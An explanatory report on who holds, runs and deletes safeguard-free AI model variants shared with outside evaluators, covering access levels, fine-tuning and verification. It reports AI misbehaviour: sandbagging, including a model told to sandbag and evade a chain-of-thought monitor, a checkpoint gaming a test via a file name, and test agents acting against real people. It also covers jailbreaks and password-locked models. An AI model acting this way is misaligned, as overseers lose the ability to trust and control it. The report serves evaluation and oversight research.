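# Custody of AI model variants without safeguards, shared between developers and external evaluators

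## What is shared when a model is tested without its safeguards

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models that currently exist. Before releasing one, its developer tests it for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers increasingly let external evaluators, which are government institutes or independent organisations, run such tests too. These evaluators want to know the worst the model can do, and the public version is a poor guide to that because the developer has added safeguards that block access to dangerous abilities.

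Testers often work with an elicited variant, a version of the model altered to show its dangerous capabilities more fully, by removing safeguards, by further training, or both. Someone has to make this variant, store it, run it and eventually delete it. When the developer and the tester are different organisations, it is not at all obvious which of them should do each task. Custody means control over a variant, together with the duty to protect it and account for its use. The chain of custody is the unbroken record of who made, received, ran, changed and deleted it.

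### What the public version hides

If a commercial chatbot refuses to explain one step in making a chemical weapon, an evaluator cannot tell from the refusal whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards prevented it from answering. Under-elicitation is testing that misses a capability because the tester did not draw it out fully. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators cannot test reliably with only the commercial product. They say its safeguards can obscure how capable the model is, and limits on the number of requests can keep evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically sound result.

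A dangerous capability can still do harm when a model has safeguards, because people do get past them. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. It worked against the best defended systems. A developer that reports only results obtained with safeguards on may therefore make its model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Evaluators still need to test the protected version to learn how well the safeguards work, but those tests cannot measure how much harm the safeguards prevent.

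Two kinds of safeguard and one limit of method separate a model's public version from its full capability. Each is in a different place, which determines what the developer or evaluator has to create to get past it.

A classifier is a filter outside the model that blocks harmful requests or outputs. The developer can switch it off for a given user by changing a permission on that user's account, without changing the model.

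Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers can't switch off that change, so they need a separate version of the model to test it without refusals. This is usually a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Unlike an account with its classifiers turned off, a helpful-only model is a separate set of weights that someone can copy, steal or forget to delete.

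Even a model that never refuses may perform below its ability if the evaluator has not found the right way to prompt it. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling a model's answers cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on the tester's technique. AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets, which let the model read and write a great deal of text per task, to understand what recent models can do in cyber tests. Access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, helps a tester distinguish a refusal or an attempt made without full effort from a real limit on the model's ability.

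Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can bring out dormant abilities that prompting does not, which gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. Some kinds of fine-tuning leave the original weights unchanged and produce an adapter, a small file of weight changes usable only with the base model. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning is especially informative where customers could do the same, either because the weights are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

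A helpful-only model gives better measurements than the public product but is also more hazardous to keep. It may contain no more knowledge, yet it will apply that knowledge for anyone with access. Charnock and colleagues mention, as an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who uses such a model for a cyberattack. Testing also produces hazardous by-products, including training data chosen to bring out a dangerous skill, notes on how to get round a filter, and lists of a classifier's weak points. An outsider could use any of these without access to the model itself.

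### Who does the testing

Two government bodies do much of this work. Britain's AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute, tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, among others, and tests how well developers' safeguards hold. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The paper is from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and was written with Google's support.

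The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, and has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre used that name in November 2026 when it asked for comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The second change was probably made because an executive order of late September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence",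 as reported in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Agreements and evaluations from before that change use the older name, CAISI.

CAISI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It said developers "frequently" supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Such variants therefore already pass routinely between companies and governments, though CAISI did not specify in the announcement how often this means sending a file.

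Among the independent organisations, METR measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks on their own. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Unlike a state institute, these organisations lack the government's own knowledge of threats. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can bring national-security expertise into their tests in a way that others cannot.

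Independent evaluators also depend heavily on what each developer will agree to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments rely on public products and public information. Deeper access usually comes through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in wider access but are also well placed to know the contracts. These contracts often leave readers of a published result unsure which variant the evaluator used and where it ran.

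### Weights, query rights and the evaluation environment

Custody of a variant covers three things, and different organisations can hold each of them.

The weights matter most, because whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can ask for the copy back but cannot verify remotely that no other copy exists.

Endpoint access is only the right to query a model that stays on someone else's computers. The evaluator sends requests and receives outputs, and the host can record the traffic, limit it or cut it off. Evaluators can get most of what they need from a helpful-only model this way.

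The evaluation environment is the set of computers, tools, credentials and network connections through which a model acts during a test. It hardly matters for a list of written questions, but it matters a great deal when the model works as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps, because the agent can affect whatever it can reach from inside the environment and can also learn things there. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing space) on its own research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later that year the institute disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations.

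In a hypothetical case, different parties control the model's weights, the access to query it, and the machines it acts on. A developer makes a helpful-only model and keeps the weights on its own servers. A government institute receives an access key that lets it query the model but not copy it. The institute tests whether the model can attack a mock company network, which it has hired from a security contractor. The contractor cannot query the model, but it runs the machines on which the model's commands take effect. If the contractor has left a route open from the mock network to the internet, the model can reach strangers' computers even though the weights are still on the developer's servers and the access key has not leaked. The developer can stop the model by closing the endpoint, but only if someone notices the problem and alerts the developer.

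"Sharing a variant" may therefore mean only opening an endpoint. Hurel and colleagues similarly separate querying a model from access to computing infrastructure in their matrix of access and risk. Among the dangers they list, model theft mainly concerns the weights, while stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended concern query rights.

An evaluator who can query a model but doesn't hold a copy can still work out parts of its internal design if the outputs are detailed enough. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such access exposed a model's size and architecture, and they warn that access to a model's internal workings might allow an evaluator to recover some of its parameters. They consider the risk manageable if the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator works through a controlled interface.

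### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator may do with a model varies between engagements, and until recently there was no common vocabulary for describing this. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels that combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses, for example | Time for testing |
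|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, its helpful-only variants and versions saved during training; read the chain of thought; switch classifiers on and off | System prompt, topics covered in safety training, how the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data, without filtering; change how the model selects its words; see the probabilities behind them; see how classifiers respond | Settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
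| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and change the model's internal states; fine-tune towards a goal the evaluator defines mathematically; test classifiers apart from the model | Contents of training data, full internal test reports, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much of a model an evaluator can see: only its outputs at AL1, some of its inner workings at AL2, and all of its internal computation at AL3. They are a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. AL1, which the paper recommends for minor updates and low-risk models, already includes helpful-only variants and switched-off classifiers, so an evaluator with "black-box access and minimal information" may be querying the most compliant version the developer has made.

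At AL1, the evaluator chooses among variants that the developer has made. Fine-tuning begins at AL2, where the evaluator can also create a new variant, with abilities the developer may not have anticipated. Charnock and colleagues regard AL2 as clearly within reach for frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. This judgement is more relaxed than their own warning that fine-tuning access yields security-critical information, which could help attackers if it leaked. They rely on technical and legal safeguards to manage that risk. AL3 was largely untried when they wrote in January 2026. Researchers had used white-box methods on models with public weights, but external evaluators had not piloted them on closed models.

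The levels also have a legal purpose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and the paper matches AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This is the paper's own interpretation, and it acknowledges that the code allows others. In practice, access still fell short of even the lowest level in some respects. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

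No level's list of model access includes handing over a copy of the weights, so even AL3 can run through an interface on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as including full access to the weights, so the term "white-box access" in a contract or report does not establish whether the evaluator received a copy. The levels also do not specify who runs the evaluation environment. Of two evaluators with identical AL2 access, one could let its fine-tuned model act in a sealed laboratory network and the other on machines with a live internet connection.

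### Receiving a variant or making one

An evaluator that needs more than the public product can ask the developer for a finished variant. The developer then knows exactly which variants exist and can keep the weights on its own systems. The evaluator has to trust that the variant is as fully elicited as the developer claims, and a helpful-only model made for general use may still fall short in the field the evaluator is testing.

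Alternatively, the evaluator can fine-tune the model itself, with its own data and methods. That makes the result more independent, but it also creates a new hazardous model, or at least an adapter and a dataset, that somebody has to take responsibility for. The developer has to hand over the weights only if the evaluator insists on running everything itself. Otherwise, the developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface to its servers, or host an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The two can also use a secure enclave, a part of a computer sealed by hardware so that even its operator cannot read what runs inside, with attestation, a cryptographic certificate showing which code the enclave is running.

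## Variants made by the developer and opened to outside testers

A developer that shares an elicited variant usually keeps it on its own servers and gives the evaluator an account to query it through. The developer therefore chooses the variant, runs it and decides when access ends. The evaluator brings its own questions and expertise, and often its own evaluation environment.

### From checkpoint to closed account

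The developer starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. It can serve that checkpoint with only the classifiers turned off. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), making a helpful-only model also requires post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

A variant may have its safeguards removed in only one field. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's September 2026 flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio received an ordinary checkpoint, a helpful-only one labelled "bio-railfree" and two versions with safeguards on. The label suggests that OpenAI had removed refusals in biology and perhaps nowhere else. If so, someone who stole the account used to access that checkpoint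 would have less to misuse.

Before the evaluator gets access, the two sides sign a contract. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and by default OpenAI gives them only models meant for the public, adding helpful-only models when the evaluation requires them. The developer then creates accounts for the evaluator's staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person's role requires, and a log of who connected and what they did. They also suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate with the evaluator, since all of this takes staff time.

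For a written test, the evaluator's software sends questions to the endpoint and scores the answers. When the model works as an agent, the software sends it a task, then runs each of the model's commands in the evaluation environment and returns the result until the model finishes or runs out of budget. Irregular reported that it used sandboxes without public internet access for its cyber tests of Astra.

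When testing is over, the evaluator reports its findings and the developer closes the accounts. The evaluator can no longer query the variant, but the variant still exists on the developer's servers, and the evaluator still has any transcripts it saved.

### What companies have opened, and for how long

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared how eight developers dealt with outside evaluators. Much of the detail comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. The table covers the five developers for which the institute found outside testing. A base model is one that has not been through post-training.

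| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Most permissive access any of them had | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots, with no statement of which safeguards were off | Under a week, according to Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research, AISI and CAISI | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Between two and three weeks |
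| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Preview version with safety filters off | Between three and five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under China's industry ministry | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not given |

For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside testing.

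The last two columns show separate maximums. xAI's five weeks and its helpful-only access may have gone to different evaluators, so possibly no evaluator had five weeks with a Grok 4 that never refused. Google DeepMind's evaluators worked without filters, but the highest access the company reported was below helpful-only, so the model could still have refused some requests because of its training. xAI and Z.ai said that outside tests finished before employees were using the model widely, whereas OpenAI's finished afterwards.

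The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe models from 2025, and their practice may have changed since. More recent information is available for OpenAI, which gave Astra's evaluators different kinds of access. SecureBio ran its capability tests with the classifiers off. Four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request. Apollo Research had a "near-final, representative version" for three days, and on two of them it could send many requests and read the model's chain of thought. AISI also reported limited time and couldn't complete its agent-based tests of how easily Astra's behaviour can be monitored. Three days is well short of the longest access any evaluator had to GPT-5, although other evaluators of Astra may have had longer.

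On a test of strategies for evading screening, the helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical. The version's overall score was 0.728, barely above the 0.726 scored by the helpful-only version of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The case for keeping the variant at home

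The main argument for this arrangement is that it adds no copies of the weights. Someone who steals an evaluator's password can query the model until the developer notices and closes the account, while someone who steals the weights can use them indefinitely. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints and tightened access to them. Every copy at another organisation would need equally strong protection.

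The developer can also stop the model if it runs on the developer's own servers. When OpenAI introduced these controls, it paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. A developer could pause an evaluator's session in the same way, but if the copy were on an institute's machines, the developer could only ask the institute to stop using it.

Developers also say that they know their models best and that outsiders shouldn't have to repeat expensive work. OpenAI gives the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that it fine-tuned adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It said that few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to run such experiments. OpenAI changed the fine-tuning in response to some of the assessors' recommendations and published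 its reasons for rejecting others.

That division of labour is reasonable, but gpt-oss is a favourable case because anyone who doubted OpenAI's estimate could download the weights after release and try to beat it. Nobody outside the company can do that with a closed model. Someone who reviews only the methods will also miss faults that appear only when the test runs. OpenAI found one in a test that asked the model to pick out proteins that bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the number of correct answers, but some interim checkpoints worked it out from a name in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI's staff learned this by reading transcripts, which a reviewer of the test's design might never see.

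The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, describes three functions of outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from results to conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. The forum considers outside assessments a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it, and thinks assessors should receive only the information they need.

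If that is right, the evaluator's dependence on the developer matters less, because nobody expects the evaluator to establish the model's full capability alone. The forum says that for an open-ended assessment, a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard, and its examples of adequate access include the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

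An endpoint is enough to confirm much of what the developer found, provided that the developer also shares its prompts and scoring rules. It is less useful for finding dangerous abilities that the developer missed, because the developer has already decided how far to go in eliciting the model's abilities.

### Depending on the developer's elicitation

Refusals alone can determine whether a model scores above or below a danger threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how involved in creating biological threats, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct. The true score is probably between the two, and a good helpful-only model would narrow the range considerably.

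A helpful-only model solves only the problem of refusals. OpenAI says its own scores are a lower bound and that better prompting, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools might bring out more capability. An evaluator using an endpoint can vary the prompts, the tools and, within its quota, the length of the runs, but can't retrain the model unless the developer also offers fine-tuning.

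The evaluator also sees only what the endpoint returns. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it hadn't been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

Developers have some reason not to try too hard when testing their own models, because a score above a threshold commits them to further safeguards and may delay a release. This incentive doesn't always determine the result. OpenAI, for example, placed Astra at the highest risk level for cyber capabilities in its own framework, based largely on its own tests.

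### Is it the model that will be released?

An evaluator has to trust that an endpoint serves the model it is named for. A developer may continue training after the evaluation ends, or connect the wrong one of several checkpoints. A dishonest developer could deliberately serve a weaker model. GPT-5's evaluators received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, so even in an honest engagement the tested variant may differ from the product.

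After release, the evaluator can ask the public model the same questions and check whether the scores match. This works fairly well for an ordinary checkpoint but badly for a helpful-only variant, because the public model refuses the questions that matter. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, but the evaluator can't see which file the server has loaded. Proving that would require something like attestation from a secure enclave.

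An evaluator who could see the probabilities behind each word of the output could compare two versions of a model much more closely. But developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because others can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

Some developers offer partial evidence that test results apply to the released model. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version that had been through the final round of safety tests. Anthropic tried to reproduce its outside evaluators' initial findings on both the snapshots and the final model. This evidence helps, but it relies on the developer's own account of how the tested and released versions are related. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and that this is often hard to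 achieve.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest.

### Test questions, time and the right to publish

Every question an evaluator sends to the developer's endpoint passes through the developer's computers. If the questions later end up in training data, the next model may do well on the test without being more capable, or learn to refuse those particular questions. A government institute's questions may also reveal knowledge of threats that it doesn't want to share.

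Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs, and Anthropic uses settings that prevent storage. OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible before release. The EU's code forbids signatories from storing or analysing this material without the evaluator's express permission. An evaluator cannot check any of this from its side of the endpoint unless hardware hides its questions from the developer. Sometimes the developer receives the material anyway, as when Google DeepMind's outside testers handed over their analyses, raw data and evaluation materials. The company's own experts then rated how severe the findings were.

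A developer that hosts a model and looks less at an evaluator's traffic can make less use of its power to cut the model off, which is one of the arrangement's main advantages. It has to monitor an agent to notice when the agent starts attacking a stranger's computer. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools inside the company, including evaluations, and can stop the work.

The developer also decides how long outside testers have access. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and judged that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way because the time was too short and the model was too often aware that it was in a test. The Frontier Model Forum says developers involve outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful signal, which leaves the decision with the developer. A developer can shorten or refuse access for commercial or political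 reasons without having to say so.

Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of any model version not yet available to the public are confidential, and an evaluator needs written approval to publish them. This restriction ends for an ordinary checkpoint when the model launches, but a helpful-only variant is never launched, so on a plain reading the most important findings would still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. It also says that payment never depends on results.

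### When a helpful-only variant scores below the threshold

In one of OpenAI's own tests of Astra, the model had to predict how single changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect the protein's function. It saw laboratory measurements for about half of 411 altered versions and predicted the rest. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and OpenAI provisionally set the danger threshold at 0.60. Ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on two other new tests, but it stayed on the safe side of the threshold in all three.

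Suppose an outside evaluator had obtained that 0.35 through an endpoint. The model may simply lack the ability, but there are other explanations. With enough access, the evaluator can largely rule out these:

- The model refused. The evaluator can read the answers and, if it has access, the chain of thought.
- A classifier was still on. The evaluator can send requests that the public product is known to block and see whether they get through.
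- The score was bad luck. The evaluator can repeat the test, if its quota and time allow.
- The evaluator's own tools were faulty. It can run a model with a known score through the same set-up.

Two more explanations it can only make less likely:

- The evaluator used poor prompts or too small a budget. Each better attempt that fails makes this less plausible, but there may always be a method that nobody tried.
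- The training that removed refusals also made the model worse. The ordinary version's higher score fits this, though it also fits chance. Since the ordinary version fell short of 0.60 too, such damage can't be the whole explanation.

Through the endpoint alone, it cannot rule out the following:

- The developer served a different or weaker model.
- The ability is there, but only fine-tuning would bring it out.
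- The threshold is in the wrong place. OpenAI set it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that choosing one was difficult.
- The model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI tested how well it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling Astra to do it. Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But if the developer can't reliably detect sandbagging with full access to the model, an evaluator with an account and a few days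 is unlikely to detect it.

The evaluator can therefore report that the variant it was given scored 0.35 on this test with these tools. To claim that the released model lacks the ability, it has to rely on the developer's word about which model it tested and on an assumption about sandbagging that neither party can check.

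## Fine-tuning by the evaluator

Someone has to train the model further to find out whether training would bring out an ability that prompting did not reveal. The evaluator can do this on the developer's machines or on its own machines, or the developer can do it and let outsiders review the work.

### Training a model that stays with the developer

An evaluator can fine-tune a closed model without having its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator writes a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer it wants, and uploads the file with a few settings, such as the number of epochs (passes through the file). The developer's machines train the model and store the result, and the evaluator gets the name of a new model that it can query like any other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and the training strengthens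 whatever behaviour scores well.

The stored result is often an adapter. LoRA, a common way of making one, leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Someone who stole only the adapter would still need the original model to use it.

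AI companies already sell fine-tuning as a service. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed supervised fine-tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini. Google offered supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. Google's and Anthropic's services came with safety mitigations. A filter that rejects dangerous training data would block the data a biosecurity tester wants to upload, which is why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning in their middle access level. To let an evaluator fine-tune an unreleased model, the developer would have to lift such restrictions for the evaluator's account and make the service available for that model.

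If the developer hands over the weights instead, the evaluator can train the model however it likes on its own machines, including with methods that no service offers. Anyone can do this with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or DeepSeek's R1. With a closed model, the developer would have to give the evaluator a copy of its most valuable file, and the evaluator would need enough computing power to train it.

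| Arrangement | Who can see the training data | Who holds the new variant | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator trains through the developer's service | Evaluator, and the developer unless technical measures prevent it | Developer | Developer, at the evaluator's request or on its own initiative |
| Evaluator trains on its own machines | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator; the developer cannot check |
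| Developer trains, outsiders review | Developer; reviewers see what it shows them | Developer | Developer |

Fine-tuning through the developer's service exposes more to the developer than ordinary testing does, because a training example contains the right answer as well as the question. A contract can forbid the developer's staff to read or keep the file, but the training software has to read it, so only something like a secure enclave could hide it from the developer completely.

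The evaluator also has to trust that the training took place. A dishonest developer could skip it and serve the old model under a new name. The evaluator could catch this by adding a harmless marker to its file, such as a nonsense question with a fixed answer, and checking that the new model has learned it. This check would not prove that the developer started from the right base model.

### What one demonstration brought out

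AISI, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic compared prompting with fine-tuning in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team tried to work out which of them were hiding abilities (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

The red team had made two of the models underperform by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt contained a password. Such password-locked models are useful in experiments because researchers can enter the password and measure the model's full ability. One of them, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. The remaining three models were not trained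 to underperform, but they were also meant to confuse the blue team. Two had odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, and the third was a small model padded to look like a large one.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and a more than 90% chance for each of the honest models, and it judged Cedar the only model fit to deploy. The team relied mainly on prompting, using worked examples and sixteen other sets of instructions, some of them Bible verses. Cedar's scores improved less with these prompts than those of two honest models.

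In the second phase the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. For each test it took one question the model had struggled with, added a correct solution by a stronger model, trained on that single example for many epochs and kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, and the team raised its estimate to 96%. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 8 from prompting, but the team ran out of time before trying it on Oak. It classified two out of five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

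Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out hidden ability than at proving that a model had been hiding it. One honest model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on a single answer. Giving Oak its password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain from fine-tuning didn't come from undoing the sandbagging. An evaluator who sees a score jump cannot be sure whether the training revealed a skill or taught one. That distinction matters a great deal if the developer will offer only a filtered chatbot, but hardly matters if outsiders will be able to train the model, because they could teach it the skill too.

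The training methods that failed are just as important for deciding who should do the fine-tuning. Training the two sandbagging models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden capability. Developers make helpful-only models in much the same way, so an evaluator could receive one that never refuses but still underperforms on purpose. Training on other tests also didn't reliably help with narrow sandbagging like Oak's. The training example has to come from the task being tested, and if that task is dangerous, a correct solution is about the most sensitive thing an evaluator could send to a developer.

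The blue team held the weights of all five models, but its successful method doesn't require holding them. A developer's service could run the method if it kept a copy of the model after each epoch and let the evaluator test all the copies.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. Both sandbagging models also came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work. The experiment best represents a malicious developer training a model to fool its evaluators, which an evaluator with ordinary endpoint access can do little about.

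### Newer ways to unlock a model

The result agrees with earlier work. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024 and found that fine-tuning reliably recovered the hidden ability. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both succeed, but only fine-tuning recovered a hidden ability to write code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal activity as it runs, failed.

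Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, challenge the finding about steering. They record a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and find the direction v that leads from the average of one to the average of the other. At a few chosen layers of the model, they then replace the internal state h with

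h − (h·v)v + t*v

where v has length 1. The subtraction removes however much of h lies along v, and the last term puts back t*, the amount found when the model is honest. Ordinary steering pushes the state in a direction without making sure that it arrives anywhere in particular. This matters because the lock behaves like a threshold. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the state about 60% of the way to its honest value, and then rose sharply.

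Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to fail whenever its prompt looked like a test. The model answered 85% of questions correctly when the prompt didn't look like a test and 4% when it did, and the edit closed 99% of that gap.

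The edit takes effect only while the model is running, so it leaves no new weights to guard. A direction worked out from school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge that the model had been withholding, so an evaluator might not have to show the developer any dangerous examples. But the method needs recordings of the model answering honestly, which the researchers could make because they had built the locks. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model may not know how to get honest answers from it. The method also failed on models with an additional defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity afresh each time the model runs.

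Reading and changing a model's internal states also requires more access than submitting training data. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that these edits require access to the weights, and that someone with that access can already use supervised fine-tuning. A developer could offer the edits through an interface instead, but fine-tuning is still simpler to request. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still called fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability.

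Fine-tuning can also change what a model believes about its situation. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes training models on invented documents about a test that developers use to spot dangerous abilities. In the documents, a model that scores too well undergoes further training that damages its abilities. The researchers then check whether the trained model deliberately scores low, or "sandbags". This can show that a model is inclined to sandbag when it expects such consequences, though not that it sandbagged on any particular evaluation. An evaluator could probably share documents like these with a developer more comfortably than worked examples of a dangerous skill, because the documents needn't contain hazardous science.

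### OpenAI trains, outsiders review

OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests until the refusal rate was near 0%. They also trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges with access to a command line.

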